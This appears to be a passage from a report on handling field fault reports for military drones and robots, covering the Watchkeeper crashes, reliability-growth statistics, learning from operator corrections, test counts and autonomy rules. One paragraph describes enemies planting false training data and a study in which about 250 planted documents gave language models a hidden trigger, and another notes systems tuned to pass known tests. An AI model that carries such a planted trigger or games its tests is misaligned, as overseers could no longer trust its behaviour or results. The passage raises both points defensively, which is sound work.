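Merging reports is hard because analysts want to group them by cause but at first know only the symptoms. If they merge too few, a common fault looks like several rare ones, and if they merge too many, they may close a case after fixing only one of its two faults. They should therefore keep every original report and make the links between reports easy to undo.

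Reproducing a rare fault can take many flights. If the drone wrongly turns home on 2 per cent of flights, testers who fly it 50 times have a 36 per cent chance (0.98⁵⁰) of never seeing the fault. They need about 150 flights for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. Feeding recorded sensor data back into the software is much cheaper, if the log is complete enough. When testers still can't reproduce the fault, the board should leave the case open and ask units for more data the next time it happens. Closing it as "no fault found" would discourage those units from reporting again.

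Many cases stall at the fifth step. The Army knew for years that Patriot's friend-or-foe equipment worked badly, but no single office was responsible for repairing it.

### When one report should outrank hundreds

The Pentagon's system-safety standard, MIL-STD-882, gives each hazard a risk level according to its worst credible harm and its likelihood. A shortened version looks like this:

| Worst credible harm | Frequent | Occasional | Remote | Improbable |
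|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death or loss of a very expensive system | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Permanent partial disability | High | Serious | Medium | Medium |
| Injury that costs working days | Serious | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Anything less | Medium | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose a programme office has 300 reports of a control tablet freezing for a few seconds while its robot is parked, and one report of a robot reversing towards a soldier. The freezing is frequent but only a nuisance, so its risk is medium. The reversing could kill someone, so its risk is at least medium even if it is rated improbable, and serious if it is rated remote, which is more likely than improbable. The office should usually put the reversing report first.

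One report is weak evidence of how likely an event is. If the event happened once in 1,000 hours of driving, the true rate could plausibly be between one in 180 hours and one in 40,000. A fleet that drives 20,000 hours a year could therefore have anything from one reversal every two years to more than 100 a year. The lower part of the range is more likely than it seems, because engineers are only looking at this event because it happened. A complicated robot has hundreds of possible rare faults, and a few will turn up early by chance. One vivid report is therefore a better reason for a quick investigation than for grounding the fleet.

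The case for putting the fault first is strongest when the log confirms the event, the operator could not have prevented it, and every robot runs the same software. The case is weaker when the log suggests a problem with one machine, such as a badly fitted sensor, or when units can easily avoid the conditions that cause the fault until engineers have a fix. A fault shouldn't move up the list merely because a general has watched a dramatic video of it.

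Sometimes the frequent minor fault should take priority. If the tablet also freezes while the robot is moving, an operator may be unable to stop it, which makes the worst credible harm much greater. Operators who get frequent false warnings also learn to ignore real ones. A board should therefore ask what would happen if a minor fault lasted longer, or if two of them happened together. Engineers working on the British Army's Watchkeeper drone could have prevented a crash by pursuing that question.

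### One symptom, five causes

The invented drone could be flying home for several quite different reasons:

| Cause | How it makes the drone fly home | Typical pattern | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware fault | A cracked antenna cable interrupts the radio link | One drone does it wherever it flies | Move the cable to another drone and see whether the fault moves too |
| Software or model error | A vision model misreads a landmark, and the drone decides it has left its permitted area | Drones with one software version do it in similar scenery | Replay the recorded data through the old and new versions |
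| Misleading interface | The "return" and "resume" buttons look alike | The log shows a valid command that the operator didn't intend | Have trained operators try both the old layout and a clearer one |
| Training gap | Operators set a high battery reserve without knowing that it triggers a return | New operators do it much more than experienced ones | Teach one group about the setting and compare it with another |
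| New enemy countermeasure | A jammer blocks the radio link | Different drones start doing it in the same area at about the same time | Fly with and without a copy of the jamming signal on a test range |

Engineers should begin with the log, because it may show at once whether the drone received a command to return, lost its link or calculated that it was in the wrong place. They should then change one thing at a time. If a technician replaces the antenna cable and installs new software on the same afternoon, nobody will know which change helped.

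Interface faults are particularly easy to confuse with training gaps, because both leave a record of an operator doing the wrong thing. The best test is whether experienced operators also press the wrong button when they are busy. If they do, more training won't help much.

In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) suggest more specific questions for learned models. Does the system give the same answer when given the same input twice? Does a tiny change in the input produce a large change in the output? Do its errors follow a pattern? Does it get gradually worse near the edge of the conditions it was designed for, or fail suddenly? The questions are for designers to ask before a system exists, but they work equally well on recorded field data.

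Larwood and colleagues also trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. In their invented example, an AI system recommends landing orders to an air traffic controller, who can't understand them in time. The controller might start ignoring the system or accept its advice without understanding it. An investigator who looked only at the controller could call either response a training gap. But the earlier cause might be a model that changes its recommendation whenever its input changes slightly.

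Countermeasures are hard to diagnose because they often arrive at the same time as other changes. Suppose an army sends a new software version first to the units at the front, where the enemy has just begun jamming. The early returns look like this:

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| No jamming | 4 of 200 flights (2%) | 2 of 100 flights (2%) |
| Jamming | 10 of 50 flights (20%) | 60 of 300 flights (20%) |
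| All flights | 14 of 250 flights (6%) | 62 of 400 flights (16%) |

The new version performs exactly as well as the old one in both places, even though the totals make it look nearly three times as bad. If the reports had no field for interference, an engineer would probably spend weeks searching the new software for a fault it doesn't have. Causes can also combine. If the new version failed more often only under jamming, the engineers would have to deal with both a countermeasure and a software error.

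### The Watchkeeper crashes

Watchkeeper is more automated than most surveillance drones of its size. A crew in a ground station tells it where to go, but an on-board computer moves the controls, and the crew cannot fly it by hand. Five Watchkeepers crashed between October 2014 and June 2018.

In the first crash, the drone's computer wrongly registered a landing during final approach and pitched the aircraft into the ground, according to Shephard Media's *Watchkeeper report details crash factors*. Investigators recreated the accident by running the drone's actual software on a test rig, which is about as convincing as the third step of FRACAS can be. A year later, another Watchkeeper crashed at Boscombe Down under different conditions that led to the same hazard in the landing logic. Someone who knew only the symptoms could have filed the two crashes separately. The ministry published the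 *Service Inquiry into the Watchkeeper (WK031) Unmanned Air Vehicle (UAV) accident* (2016) nine months after the second crash, though engineers may well have known its main findings earlier.

The third crash is the most useful for learning how to find causes. The Defence Safety Authority's *Loss of Watchkeeper (WK042) Unmanned Air Vehicle over Cardigan Bay* (2019) describes a flight on 3 February 2017 by the manufacturer, Thales, to test the drone's ice protection. The drone encountered no ice, but it spent a long time in cloud and then descended through sleet and rain.

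| Time | What the crew saw | What was probably happening |
|---|---|---|
| 10:39 | A caution about the airspeed sensors, which cleared after 14 seconds | Water briefly blocked a sensor tube, and a heater cleared it |
| From 10:56 | The same caution again, several times | Water was collecting in the tubes |
| From 11:05 | The nose rising and falling about every 27 seconds | The computer was reacting to false airspeeds |
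| 11:15 | The drone dropping rapidly | It had flown too slowly and stalled |

An aircraft usually measures its airspeed with a pitot tube, which faces forwards and catches the oncoming air. A computer subtracts the pressure of the still air outside from the pressure in the tube, and a larger difference means a higher speed. If water blocks the tube, the pressure inside stays the same. If the aircraft then climbs, the outside pressure falls, the difference grows and the computer calculates that the aircraft is speeding up.

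The effect is large for a slow aircraft. At 60 knots and about 3,300 feet, the pressure difference is only about 580 pascals, and a climb of 100 feet lowers the outside pressure by about 330 pascals. If every tube were completely blocked, the computer would calculate 75 knots after that climb and 39 knots after a descent of 100 feet, which is below the 43 knots at which this drone stalled.

Watchkeeper's computer treated such false readings as true. When the speed seemed too high, it reduced power and raised the nose, which made the drone climb and the false speed rise further. Then the blockage briefly cleared, or the computer rejected the bad reading, and the speed suddenly seemed too low. The computer lowered the nose and added power, and the cycle began again. It also started more than 30 automatic manoeuvres to prevent a stall, during which it ignored the crew's commands. In the last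 cycle the drone really was too slow, but the computer calculated that its speed was safe and did nothing.

The companies' engineers at first suggested that a violent gust had damaged the drone's tail, because the drone had recorded the wind swinging round and strengthening from 37 to 53 knots in 27 seconds. A forecaster thought such a change very unlikely at that height, and the weather radar showed no sign of it. The investigators then noticed that the drone calculates wind from its own airspeed, so the blocked tubes had probably caused a false wind reading. They worked out the real airspeed from the drone's satellite position and the wind on the radar. They still thought it highly likely that part of the tail had jammed or been damaged in the last few minutes, and couldn't rule out that this had helped to cause the loss of control.

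They had to do all this without the drone, which they never found. The ground station had recorded only some of the data, at four readings a second, while the drone's computer worked with up to 20 a second. The programme had earlier decided against a locator beacon, partly because the crew sits safely on the ground. That reasoning makes sense for crew safety but overlooks what engineers learn from wreckage.

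### The warnings before the third crash

The Defence Safety Authority found that engineers could have foreseen the problem. On a flight in July 2012, a drone had repeatedly levelled off while climbing because of a blockage in one tube. On another in January 2016, both tubes gave bad readings, briefly at the same time. Engineers had correctly traced the cautions to blocked tubes. But they had checked only that the computer rejected some bad readings, and had not looked for any that it accepted. When the inquiry looked, it found several. The computer had accepted them because of extra rules in the software that Thales did not know about. Its partner Elbit had designed the aircraft and owned the design. Thales could read Elbit's documents but could not copy all of them.

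The designers had also thought it very unlikely that both tubes would block at once. If each tube blocks on one flight in 100 and the blockages are independent, both will block on one flight in 10,000. But the tubes fly through the same cloud. Suppose one flight in ten goes through very wet cloud, where each tube independently has a one in ten chance of blocking, and that the tubes never block elsewhere. Each tube still blocks on one flight in 100, but both block on one in 1,000. The inquiry found no evidence that anyone had studied how likely a double blockage was or how long it might last.

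The crew also made a mistake, though an understandable one. When the first caution appeared, the second pilot correctly read from the reference cards that they should land as soon as possible. The commander continued because the caution had cleared. In all three of the first Watchkeeper crashes, crews had typically waited to see whether warnings would clear, since so many did. The cards ran to 265 pages, compared with 80 for an Army helicopter. Under the cards, crews were to land if some of the airspeed sensors failed, but if all of them failed, the advice was to manoeuvre gently and check the controls. By the final minutes the crew had too many warnings to acknowledge, and the inquiry concluded that nothing they could have done then would have saved the drone.

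The inquiry would therefore have been wrong to stop at "operator error". Its 17 recommendations covered most of the kinds of change that a report can lead to. They included a more reliable way of measuring airspeed, fewer and clearer warnings, shorter and less ambiguous instructions, and simulations of the whole system with many more combinations of sensor failures. The inquiry also recommended that Thales investigate every warning and oddity after a test flight, and that testers independent of the company take part in trials.

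A fourth Watchkeeper crashed into the same bay seven weeks after the third, and the remaining 52 stayed on the ground for four months, according to The Register's *Two drones, two crashes in two months* (2017). The weather is a reason not to merge the two cases, since Defence Safety Authority (2019) records good visibility and only scattered cloud for the fourth flight. Its crew saw engine speeds that the engine could not physically produce, so at least some of the readings must have been false. The false readings are a similarity to the third crash, but they do not show that both crashes had the same cause.

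Britain's Defence Accident Investigation Branch can investigate events much smaller than a crash, including near misses, and does so without assigning blame. But in its annual report for 2025/26, the Defence Safety Authority described pressure to introduce new systems quickly while workforce problems persist. In those conditions, staff may not have time to look into a caution that lasted 14 seconds, and analysis of flights that ended safely is easy to cut.

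### Comparing accidents across the services

An inquiry can explain one crash in detail but can't show how typical it was. To find that out, researchers classify many accidents in the same way and compare them. A common scheme is the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), which divides human causes into four levels: the operator's unsafe acts, the conditions that made those acts likely, supervision, and decisions by the wider organisation. In the third Watchkeeper crash, continuing the flight after the first caution would be an unsafe act, while the confusing cards and frequent false warnings would be conditions.

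Anthony Tvaryanas, William Thompson and Stefan Constable used HFACS in 2006 to compare 221 drone mishaps over ten years in the US Air Force, Army and Navy. They found human causes in about 60 per cent. The services differed in which factors predicted an unsafe act:

| Service | Factors that predicted unsafe acts |
|---|---|
| Air Force | Equipment and controls, and operators' attention and thinking |
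| Army | Organisational processes, operators' attitudes and behaviour, and crew coordination |
| Navy | Organisational processes, supervision, planning, surroundings, equipment, and crew coordination |

Skill errors were more common in the Air Force, and rule-breaking in the Army. A better control station might therefore have prevented more accidents in the Air Force than in the Army, where crew training and management seem to have mattered more. A designer who heard from only one service could easily choose the wrong remedy for the others.

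The comparison can't show that the services themselves caused these differences, because the services flew different drones, chose different people to operate them and investigated accidents differently. Remote pilots also did much of the flying on most of the aircraft, so the proportions may not apply to drones that fly themselves. Tvaryanas and Thompson (2008), in *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data*, avoided some of these problems by studying a single type of aircraft. They coded 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from Air Force records and looked for recurring paths from higher-level decisions to crew errors.

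A more recent study by Richardson covered accidents involving civil and other remotely piloted aircraft from 2008 to 2019. Technical failures were the largest cause overall, and most of the accidents with human causes were classified as unsafe acts. The high share of unsafe acts may partly reflect how investigators work. Logs usually record the operator's last action but not a purchasing decision made ten years earlier. If an investigator looks no further than the operator, the database will contain only an unsafe act.

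### Measuring whether faults are becoming rarer

Once engineers have begun fixing faults, they need to know whether the system as a whole is getting better. In the early 1960s James Duane, an engineer at General Electric, noticed that failures of equipment under development often followed a simple curve. Larry Crow of the Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) later turned this into a statistical model, now called Crow-AMSAA:

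N(t) = λt^β

N(t) is the expected number of events by time t, and λ sets the scale. If β is below 1, events are becoming rarer and the system is improving. If β is 1, the rate is constant, and if it is above 1, the system is getting worse.

Suppose operators of a robot have intervened 20 times by hour 100 of autonomous driving and 40 times by hour 400. The hours have quadrupled while the interventions have doubled, so 4^β = 2 and β is 0.5. Since 100^0.5 is 10, λ must be 2, and the curve is N(t) = 2√t. The current rate is the slope of the curve:

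rate = λβt^(β − 1) = 1/√t

At hour 400 this gives one intervention every 20 hours. The average since the beginning is 40 interventions in 400 hours, or one every 10 hours. A commander deciding whether to use the robot next week should care about the current rate, because the average still includes faults engineers have fixed. The current rate always equals the average multiplied by β.

The model also gives a rough forecast of when interventions will fall to one every 40 hours. This happens when √t reaches 40, at hour 1,600, so the programme office should plan for another 1,200 hours of driving and about 40 more interventions. Improvement slows because engineers tend to find the common faults first.

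Two points are enough for the arithmetic but not for a good estimate. With the time of every event, t₁ to tₙ, over a total of T hours, the standard estimate is:

β = n / (ln(T/t₁) + ln(T/t₂) + ... + ln(T/tₙ))

If 40 events gave an estimate of 0.5, the true value would plausibly lie between about 0.36 and 0.67. That range is good evidence of improvement, but the forecast of 1,600 hours could still be badly wrong.

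The model assumes that the robot keeps doing much the same job while engineers gradually improve it. A new mission breaks this assumption. Suppose the unit moves from country tracks to a town and intervenes ten times in the next 100 hours. The curve predicts about five, and chance alone would produce ten or more only about 2 per cent of the time. Towns may be harder, so the robot hasn't necessarily become worse. Engineers should keep a separate curve for each kind of mission.

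A big software update can also invalidate the curve. Small fixes bend it gradually, but a new version with a retrained model may remove many old faults at once and add new ones. It is safest to start a new curve and see whether the new version does better over comparable hours. An adapting enemy is harder to handle, because the rate can jump without any change to the robot and jump again when designers respond, so a curve fitted to last month's jamming is of little use for predicting the effects of next month's.

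Even a smooth curve can mislead when the events are interventions, because operators decide when to intervene. If they come to trust the robot too much, they will catch fewer of its mistakes, and β will fall as if the robot were improving. Engineers can check for this by reviewing random stretches of driving in which nobody intervened. They should also plot dangerous events separately, since a large drop in harmless interventions can hide a constant number of serious ones. Watchkeeper's airspeed cautions became less common once crews used the heaters in the tubes, so a growth curve might have looked encouraging even though the drone still had no safe response when both tubes blocked at once.

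## Changing, retesting and reapproving the software

Once engineers know why a machine misbehaved, they can usually fix it in several ways. For the invented supply robot that mistook dust for a wall and reversed towards a soldier, they could change a rule in the software, change what the operator sees, limit where units may use the robot, or retrain the model that detects obstacles. These fixes differ in cost and speed, and even more in how much retesting they need.

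### Four kinds of change

The times in this table are rough.

| Change | Example for the robot | Cost | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter or rule | Stop and ask before reversing | Hours to write, days to test | The robot gets stuck more often |
| Interface | Sound a warning and count down five seconds before reversing | Days or weeks, plus time for crews to learn it | Busy operators ignore one more alert |
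| Limit on use | No autonomous driving in thick dust | Almost nothing, but the robot does less work | Crews forget the limit or can't tell when it applies |
| Retrained model | Teach the detector what dust looks like | Weeks of collecting and labelling data | New errors in places nobody thought to check |

A parameter is a number such as the robot's top speed or the certainty the detector needs before it reports an obstacle. Parameters are quick to change, but a change that reduces one kind of error often increases another. Suppose that at a threshold of 50 per cent certainty, the detector reports 95 per cent of real obstacles and mistakes 20 per cent of dust clouds for obstacles. At 80 per cent certainty, those figures fall to 85 and 5 per cent. Over 1,000 obstacles and 50 dust clouds, raising the threshold removes seven or eight false alarms and adds 100 missed obstacles. An engineer who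 had read only the reports of false alarms from dust might think this was an improvement.

Some rules have a smaller trade-off. Larwood and colleagues describe a light that is green when a reading is above 50 per cent and red otherwise, so small fluctuations around 50 make it flicker between the two colours. The remedy is hysteresis, the use of separate thresholds for switching on and off. If the robot reported a wall at 60 per cent certainty and withdrew the report only below 40, it would stop and start much less in thin dust, though it would react slightly later.

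A limit on use gives the fastest protection, because a commander can order it the same day. Larwood and colleagues suggest adding a safety margin around the conditions a system was designed for, or a warning when the system nears the edge of those conditions, but they accept that the edge may be hard to detect. A robot that can't distinguish dust from a wall can't reliably warn that it is entering dust, so the operator has to judge when it is. Somebody also has to lift the limit after the repair, or units may still be carrying water by hand in dusty weather years later.

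Of the four options, only retraining deals with the detector's mistake itself. But it adjusts a huge number of internal values at once, so it can change behaviour the engineers meant to leave alone. The programme office would probably do best to impose the limit today, change the reversing rule this week, and install a retrained model only after it has passed its tests.

### Learning from operators' corrections

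Engineers can stage some dust clouds to train the new model, but operators also produce examples. Each time an operator takes over, the log can capture where the software did badly and what the operator did instead. This requires the robot to record its sensor readings, the command its software generated, the operator's command and the time of each, starting a few seconds before the takeover. The operator's reason should also be recorded, since not every takeover means a fault.

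Researchers from the Army Research Laboratory and the University of Texas at Austin developed an early version of this for a small wheeled robot. In *APPLI* (2020), they left the navigation software alone and learned only its parameters, such as the top speed and how far to stay from obstacles. The method works like this:

1. A designer chooses default parameters that work reasonably well in most places.
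2. A person watches the robot drive and takes over by remote control when it does badly.
3. For each takeover, an algorithm searches for the parameters that would have made the navigation software drive most like the person.
4. A second model learns to recognise the kind of situation in which each takeover happened.
5. In use, the robot switches to the matching parameters if the second model is confident enough, and otherwise keeps the defaults.

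*APPL* (2021), an overview of this research, describes two types of takeover. Some are unavoidable because the robot is about to crash or can't find a way through. Others are optional, as when the robot crawls across open ground and the person shows it that it could go faster. According to the overview, the robot uses several sets of parameters because with a single set "being good at everything often means being great at nothing".

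The robot did better with APPLI than with its default parameters or with parameters learned from a complete demonstration drive. The team also tried the method on a second course and in 300 simulated environments. A follow-up, APPLE, required even less from people, who only had to rate the robot's driving as it went along. This suits soldiers who have never driven a robot remotely. But a rating doesn't show what the robot should have done, so the algorithm has to try different parameters to find out.

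Many newer robots have few such parameters to adjust, because a learned model turns camera images more or less directly into steering. Engineers can train the model to copy a good driver, but a good driver rarely drifts towards a ditch, so the recordings rarely show how to steer away from one. Suppose the model makes a mistake on one step in 1,000 and each run lasts 100 steps. It averages 0.1 wrong steps per run if it recovers immediately, but about five if it never recovers, because every step after the first mistake is also wrong.

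Stéphane Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Drew Bagnell published a remedy in 2011. They called it DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation":

1. A person drives, and engineers train a first model to copy the recordings.
2. The model drives, and gets into situations that the person would have avoided.
3. The person labels each of those situations with the command he or she would have given.
4. Engineers add the new examples to all the old ones and train another model.
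5. They repeat the cycle and keep the model that does best in tests.

The labelling is awkward, because people steer badly when the vehicle doesn't respond to them. A 2019 variant, HG-DAgger, lets the person take over and adds only those stretches to the data, which is close to what an operator in the field already does. ThriftyDAgger, from 2021, has the robot ask for help when a situation is unfamiliar or risky, so that people have to interrupt their other work less often. Sirius, another system from the University of Texas, gives less weight to the moments just before each takeover, when the robot was probably already going wrong.

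Newer work suggests that corrections are worth collecting. In 2025 Haoyuan Cai, Zhenghao Peng and Bolei Zhou trained a system to learn when to ask for help. In simulated tasks that included driving, they reported a 40 per cent improvement over ThriftyDAgger in how much people had to intervene and how efficiently the system learned. In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described a model that learned from its own attempts and from people's corrections. This training more than doubled the model's output on some of its hardest tasks, such as making espresso, and roughly halved its failures. Neither team was working in mud or near a jammer, so it is hard to predict how much a military vehicle would gain.

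### What can go wrong with corrections

Operators make most of their corrections in unusual situations. If a robot does 1 per cent of its driving in dust but receives 60 per cent of its corrections there, a model trained mainly on corrections may learn to drive very slowly on clear roads too. Engineers therefore need to add plenty of ordinary driving to the training data. They can't assume that driving was good just because nobody took over, since the operator may have been looking elsewhere.

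Operators also disagree with one another. If half of them steer left round a tree and half steer right, a simple model that averages their commands will steer the robot into the tree. More elaborate models can learn both routes, but they can't resolve real disagreements, such as how close a robot should pass to a resting soldier. Somebody in the unit has to decide that before the engineers train the model.

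A retrained model can lose old skills while it gains new ones. Suppose that in 1,000 trips, ten go through dust and 300 take place at night. Retraining cuts the failure rate in dust from 25 per cent to 5 but raises it at night from 2 per cent to 6:

| | Trips | Failures before | Failures after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dust | 10 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Night | 300 | 6 | 18 |
| Total | 310 | 8.5 | 18.5 |

The units that complained about dust would be pleased, even though failures had more than doubled. APPLI is less prone to this problem because it keeps the default parameters in unfamiliar situations, though it can still misidentify a situation. With a model like the robot's detector, engineers have to keep the old training data and retest the old skills every time they change it.

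An enemy can also plant false data. It could send fake corrections from a captured control tablet, but it might not need to break into anything. If operators always stop their robots at a certain kind of roadblock, and the robots learn from this, the enemy can build more of those roadblocks. It would be rash to rely on a large dataset for protection. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a hidden trigger to both a small language model and one more than 20 times larger. That trigger only made the models produce gibberish, and a robot's detector might behave differently.

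Engineers can make it harder to plant false data by having each robot sign its logs cryptographically and by recording where every training example came from. If a unit loses a tablet, they can then remove everything the tablet sent after the date of the loss and retrain the model. They should also keep a set of test cases that nothing from the field can alter.

### How many trials a change needs

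Before units get the new version, somebody has to show that it is safe enough. If a system fails on a share p of its trials, the chance that it gets through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, testers need so many trials that a system failing 1 per cent of the time would get through by luck no more than 5 per cent of the time:

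0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

That takes 299 trials without a single failure. A handy approximation is 3/p.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials without a failure | Time at 20 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 2 days |
| 1% | 299 | 15 days |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 5 months |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 4 years |

To allow for one failure, testers have to plan 473 trials, and to allow for two they have to plan 628. Even a system that fails once in 200 trials on average, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 per cent chance of passing the stricter test of 299 trials with no failures. The trials also have to resemble real use, because 299 runs along the same dry track don't test how the system performs in dust.

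This much testing is hard to fit between modern software updates. Ukrainian drone firms say they make changes every week. At 20 trials a day, testers would have completed only 140 of the 299 trials on one version when the next arrived, and they couldn't simply combine the results, because the versions differ. The gap between coding and testing speeds may widen as AI makes code quicker to write. A programmer with an AI model may be able to write the robot's new reversing rule in minutes, but the 299 test drives would take as long as before. The Pentagon's guidance on "Accelerated Mission Software", which took effect on 8 September 2026, sets procedures for AI-assisted development, according to Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*.

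Testing ten robots at once would help if the testers had enough space and staff. Small companies often have nowhere suitable to test. *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing* (Albon, 2025) describes a trial in Alaska in June 2025 at which five companies tried drones and radios against simulated enemy jamming. Most had never flown their systems outside a laboratory before. Several struggled at first to hold a target or follow a route, partly because of the jamming and partly because their technology was less mature than expected.

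The Defense Innovation Unit, which ran the trial, wanted to see whether companies could return with something better the next day, and several had made progress by the end of the four days. Such a trial is a good way to learn whether a fix helps at all, but four days is far too short to show that failures are below 1 per cent. These tests are also hard to arrange, because jamming can disturb civilian navigation and communications, and organisers need approval under Pentagon, Federal Aviation Administration and Federal Communications Commission rules. The unit has set up a group to look for ways round these obstacles.

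### Regression tests, simulation and staged release

Engineers can't test every version from the beginning, so they have to reuse as much evidence as they safely can. They do this mainly with regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to check that it hasn't broken anything. Every closed report should add a test. For the supply robot, engineers would keep the original recording of the dust cloud and variations with thinner dust, lower sun or a person standing behind the cloud. These tests can protect crews for years after the operator who reported the near miss has left the army.

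Testers have to run each test more than once when software behaves slightly differently each time. If a fault appears on one run in ten, a single run will miss it 90 per cent of the time. Engineers can also tune a system, perhaps without meaning to, until it passes the tests they know about. Independent testers should therefore keep some test cases secret from them.

Comparing the old and new versions of the software saves a lot of work. Suppose engineers feed 10,000 recorded scenes to both the old and the new detector, and the two disagree on 120. People can review those in a day or two and decide which detector was right. The comparison won't reveal mistakes that both versions make, and it works less well for steering. Once the new version turns left where the old one went straight on, the rest of the recording no longer shows what the vehicle's cameras would have seen.

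A simulator solves that problem by generating new images as the robot moves, and it can run thousands of drives overnight. But if its programmers have drawn dust as a thin grey haze, 299 perfect drives show only that the robot can cope with that haze. Engineers can check a simulator by recreating the conditions of known field failures and seeing whether the old software fails in the same way. Soldiers then have to try the real machine, and they need proper training first. In the Army's 2006 test of new Patriot software, poor crew training made it hard to tell which failures the software had caused.

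After these tests, the programme office can release the new version in stages:

1. The new version runs on a few robots without controlling them, while the old version drives, and engineers study where the two disagree.
2. A few robots drive with the new version, under close supervision.
3. One or two ordinary units get it.
4. If the results are good, everybody gets it.

Staged release catches common faults but often misses rare ones. Suppose ten robots each drive five hours a day for five days, or 250 hours in total. If the new version has a fault that appears on average every 50 hours, the chance of seeing it is over 99 per cent. If the fault appears every 1,000 hours, the chance is only 22 per cent. The office should decide in advance what would stop the release, because after months of work people find it easy to explain away one bad event. It should also give the old and new versions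 to similar units in the same area, so that local jamming doesn't distort the comparison.

Rollback means returning to the previous version of the software. It works best if the old version is still stored on the robot, so that a crew can switch back in minutes without a radio link. But if engineers wrote the update to defeat a new jammer, rolling back makes the robot vulnerable again. Machines that coordinate with each other may also stop doing so if half of them have been rolled back. For a munition that chooses its own target, rollback can help only with later launches, so most of the checking has to happen before the update is used.

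### What the rules require

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, last revised in January 2023. After a weapon's initial operational tests, any further change must be tested to make sure it hasn't degraded critical safety features. The directive calls for regression tests, automated where feasible. According to a Congressional Research Service primer (2026), the requirement includes changes that come from machine learning.

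The directive doesn't set a number of trials. Testers could meet it with 29 drives or 2,995, depending on what they and the officials above them consider adequate. This flexibility is reasonable, since a new radio setting and a new target-recognition model don't need the same amount of testing, but it also allows a hurried programme to test too little.

Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials, once before formal development and again before fielding. A weapon needs their approval again if changes to its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures make its risks fundamentally different. Many of the systems that operators report on don't need this approval. A drone that attacks a target its operator has selected normally counts as semi-autonomous, which makes it exempt. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attack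 are also exempt. The supply robot isn't a weapon, so only the ordinary safety rules apply to it.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review, but not the legal one, when there is an urgent military need. The *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the department to notify Congress of any waiver within 30 days, with its reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration.

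On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year. The deadline fell in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. CSIS also argues for treating the whole "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, a software update to a targeting network could count as a change to a weapon, even if the drone or missile itself stayed the same.

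Senator Ruben Gallego, a Marine Corps veteran, objected to the speed of the revision. In a letter, Gallego (2026) asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risks if the new version "compresses" testing. He also warned that an enemy might deliberately manipulate hastily fielded systems into harming allies or civilians, so that the United States loses access to bases, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). It is unclear from the order whether testing will get weaker. A yearly review could equally be used to add clearer rules for retrained models, which the 2023 text covers only in general terms.

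International law adds a separate check. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a country that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The protocol binds Britain and Ukraine but not the United States, which reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

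Article 36 doesn't define when an updated weapon becomes a new one. The International Committee of the Red Cross advises countries to review a weapon again after modifications that change its function or effects. Lawyers would hardly need to examine a change to how a drone switches radio channels, but they should certainly examine one that adds trucks to the targets it may attack, since civilians drive trucks too. A retrained model with the same list of targets is harder to classify, because it may confuse tractors with tanks more often than the old one, and only test results will show whether it does.

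Lawyers can't hold a full review every week. One solution is to agree in the first review on limits for future updates. For example, the lawyers could approve updates in advance as long as the list of targets stays the same and the new version makes no more misidentifications than the old one on an agreed set of tests. They would review any update outside those limits. The arrangement is only as good as the tests, so the lawyers need somebody who can explain what the tests leave out.

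Britain has its own lawyers review new weapons, and in its 2022 policy on military AI it promised "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A Ministry of Defence rulebook of November 2024, JSP 936, makes teams responsible for managing an AI system's risks throughout its life, so initial approval isn't enough. Military aircraft, including large drones, come under older and stricter rules. Engineers have to classify each design change as minor or major, and the regulator must approve the major ones. This works well for a new wing, but it is hard to know whether retraining a model is a minor change before anyone has tested the result.

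### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

All these approvals depend on honest test results, and in 2025 the Pentagon cut back the office that checks them. The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees the services' tests of major weapons under realistic conditions, judges whether their test plans are good enough, and reports to the Secretary of Defense and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983 after several scandals over poorly tested weapons.

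The Department of Defense memo *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (27 May 2025) cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" were slowing the delivery of weapons, and estimated that the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year.

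Published counts of the civilian staff before the cut range from 89 to 126, which is partly why critics quote such different percentages. The table uses figures from GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026).

| Authorised civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
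| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained 15 posts, but only one was in land warfare, which had lost the most. The number of programmes the office oversees fell from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons.

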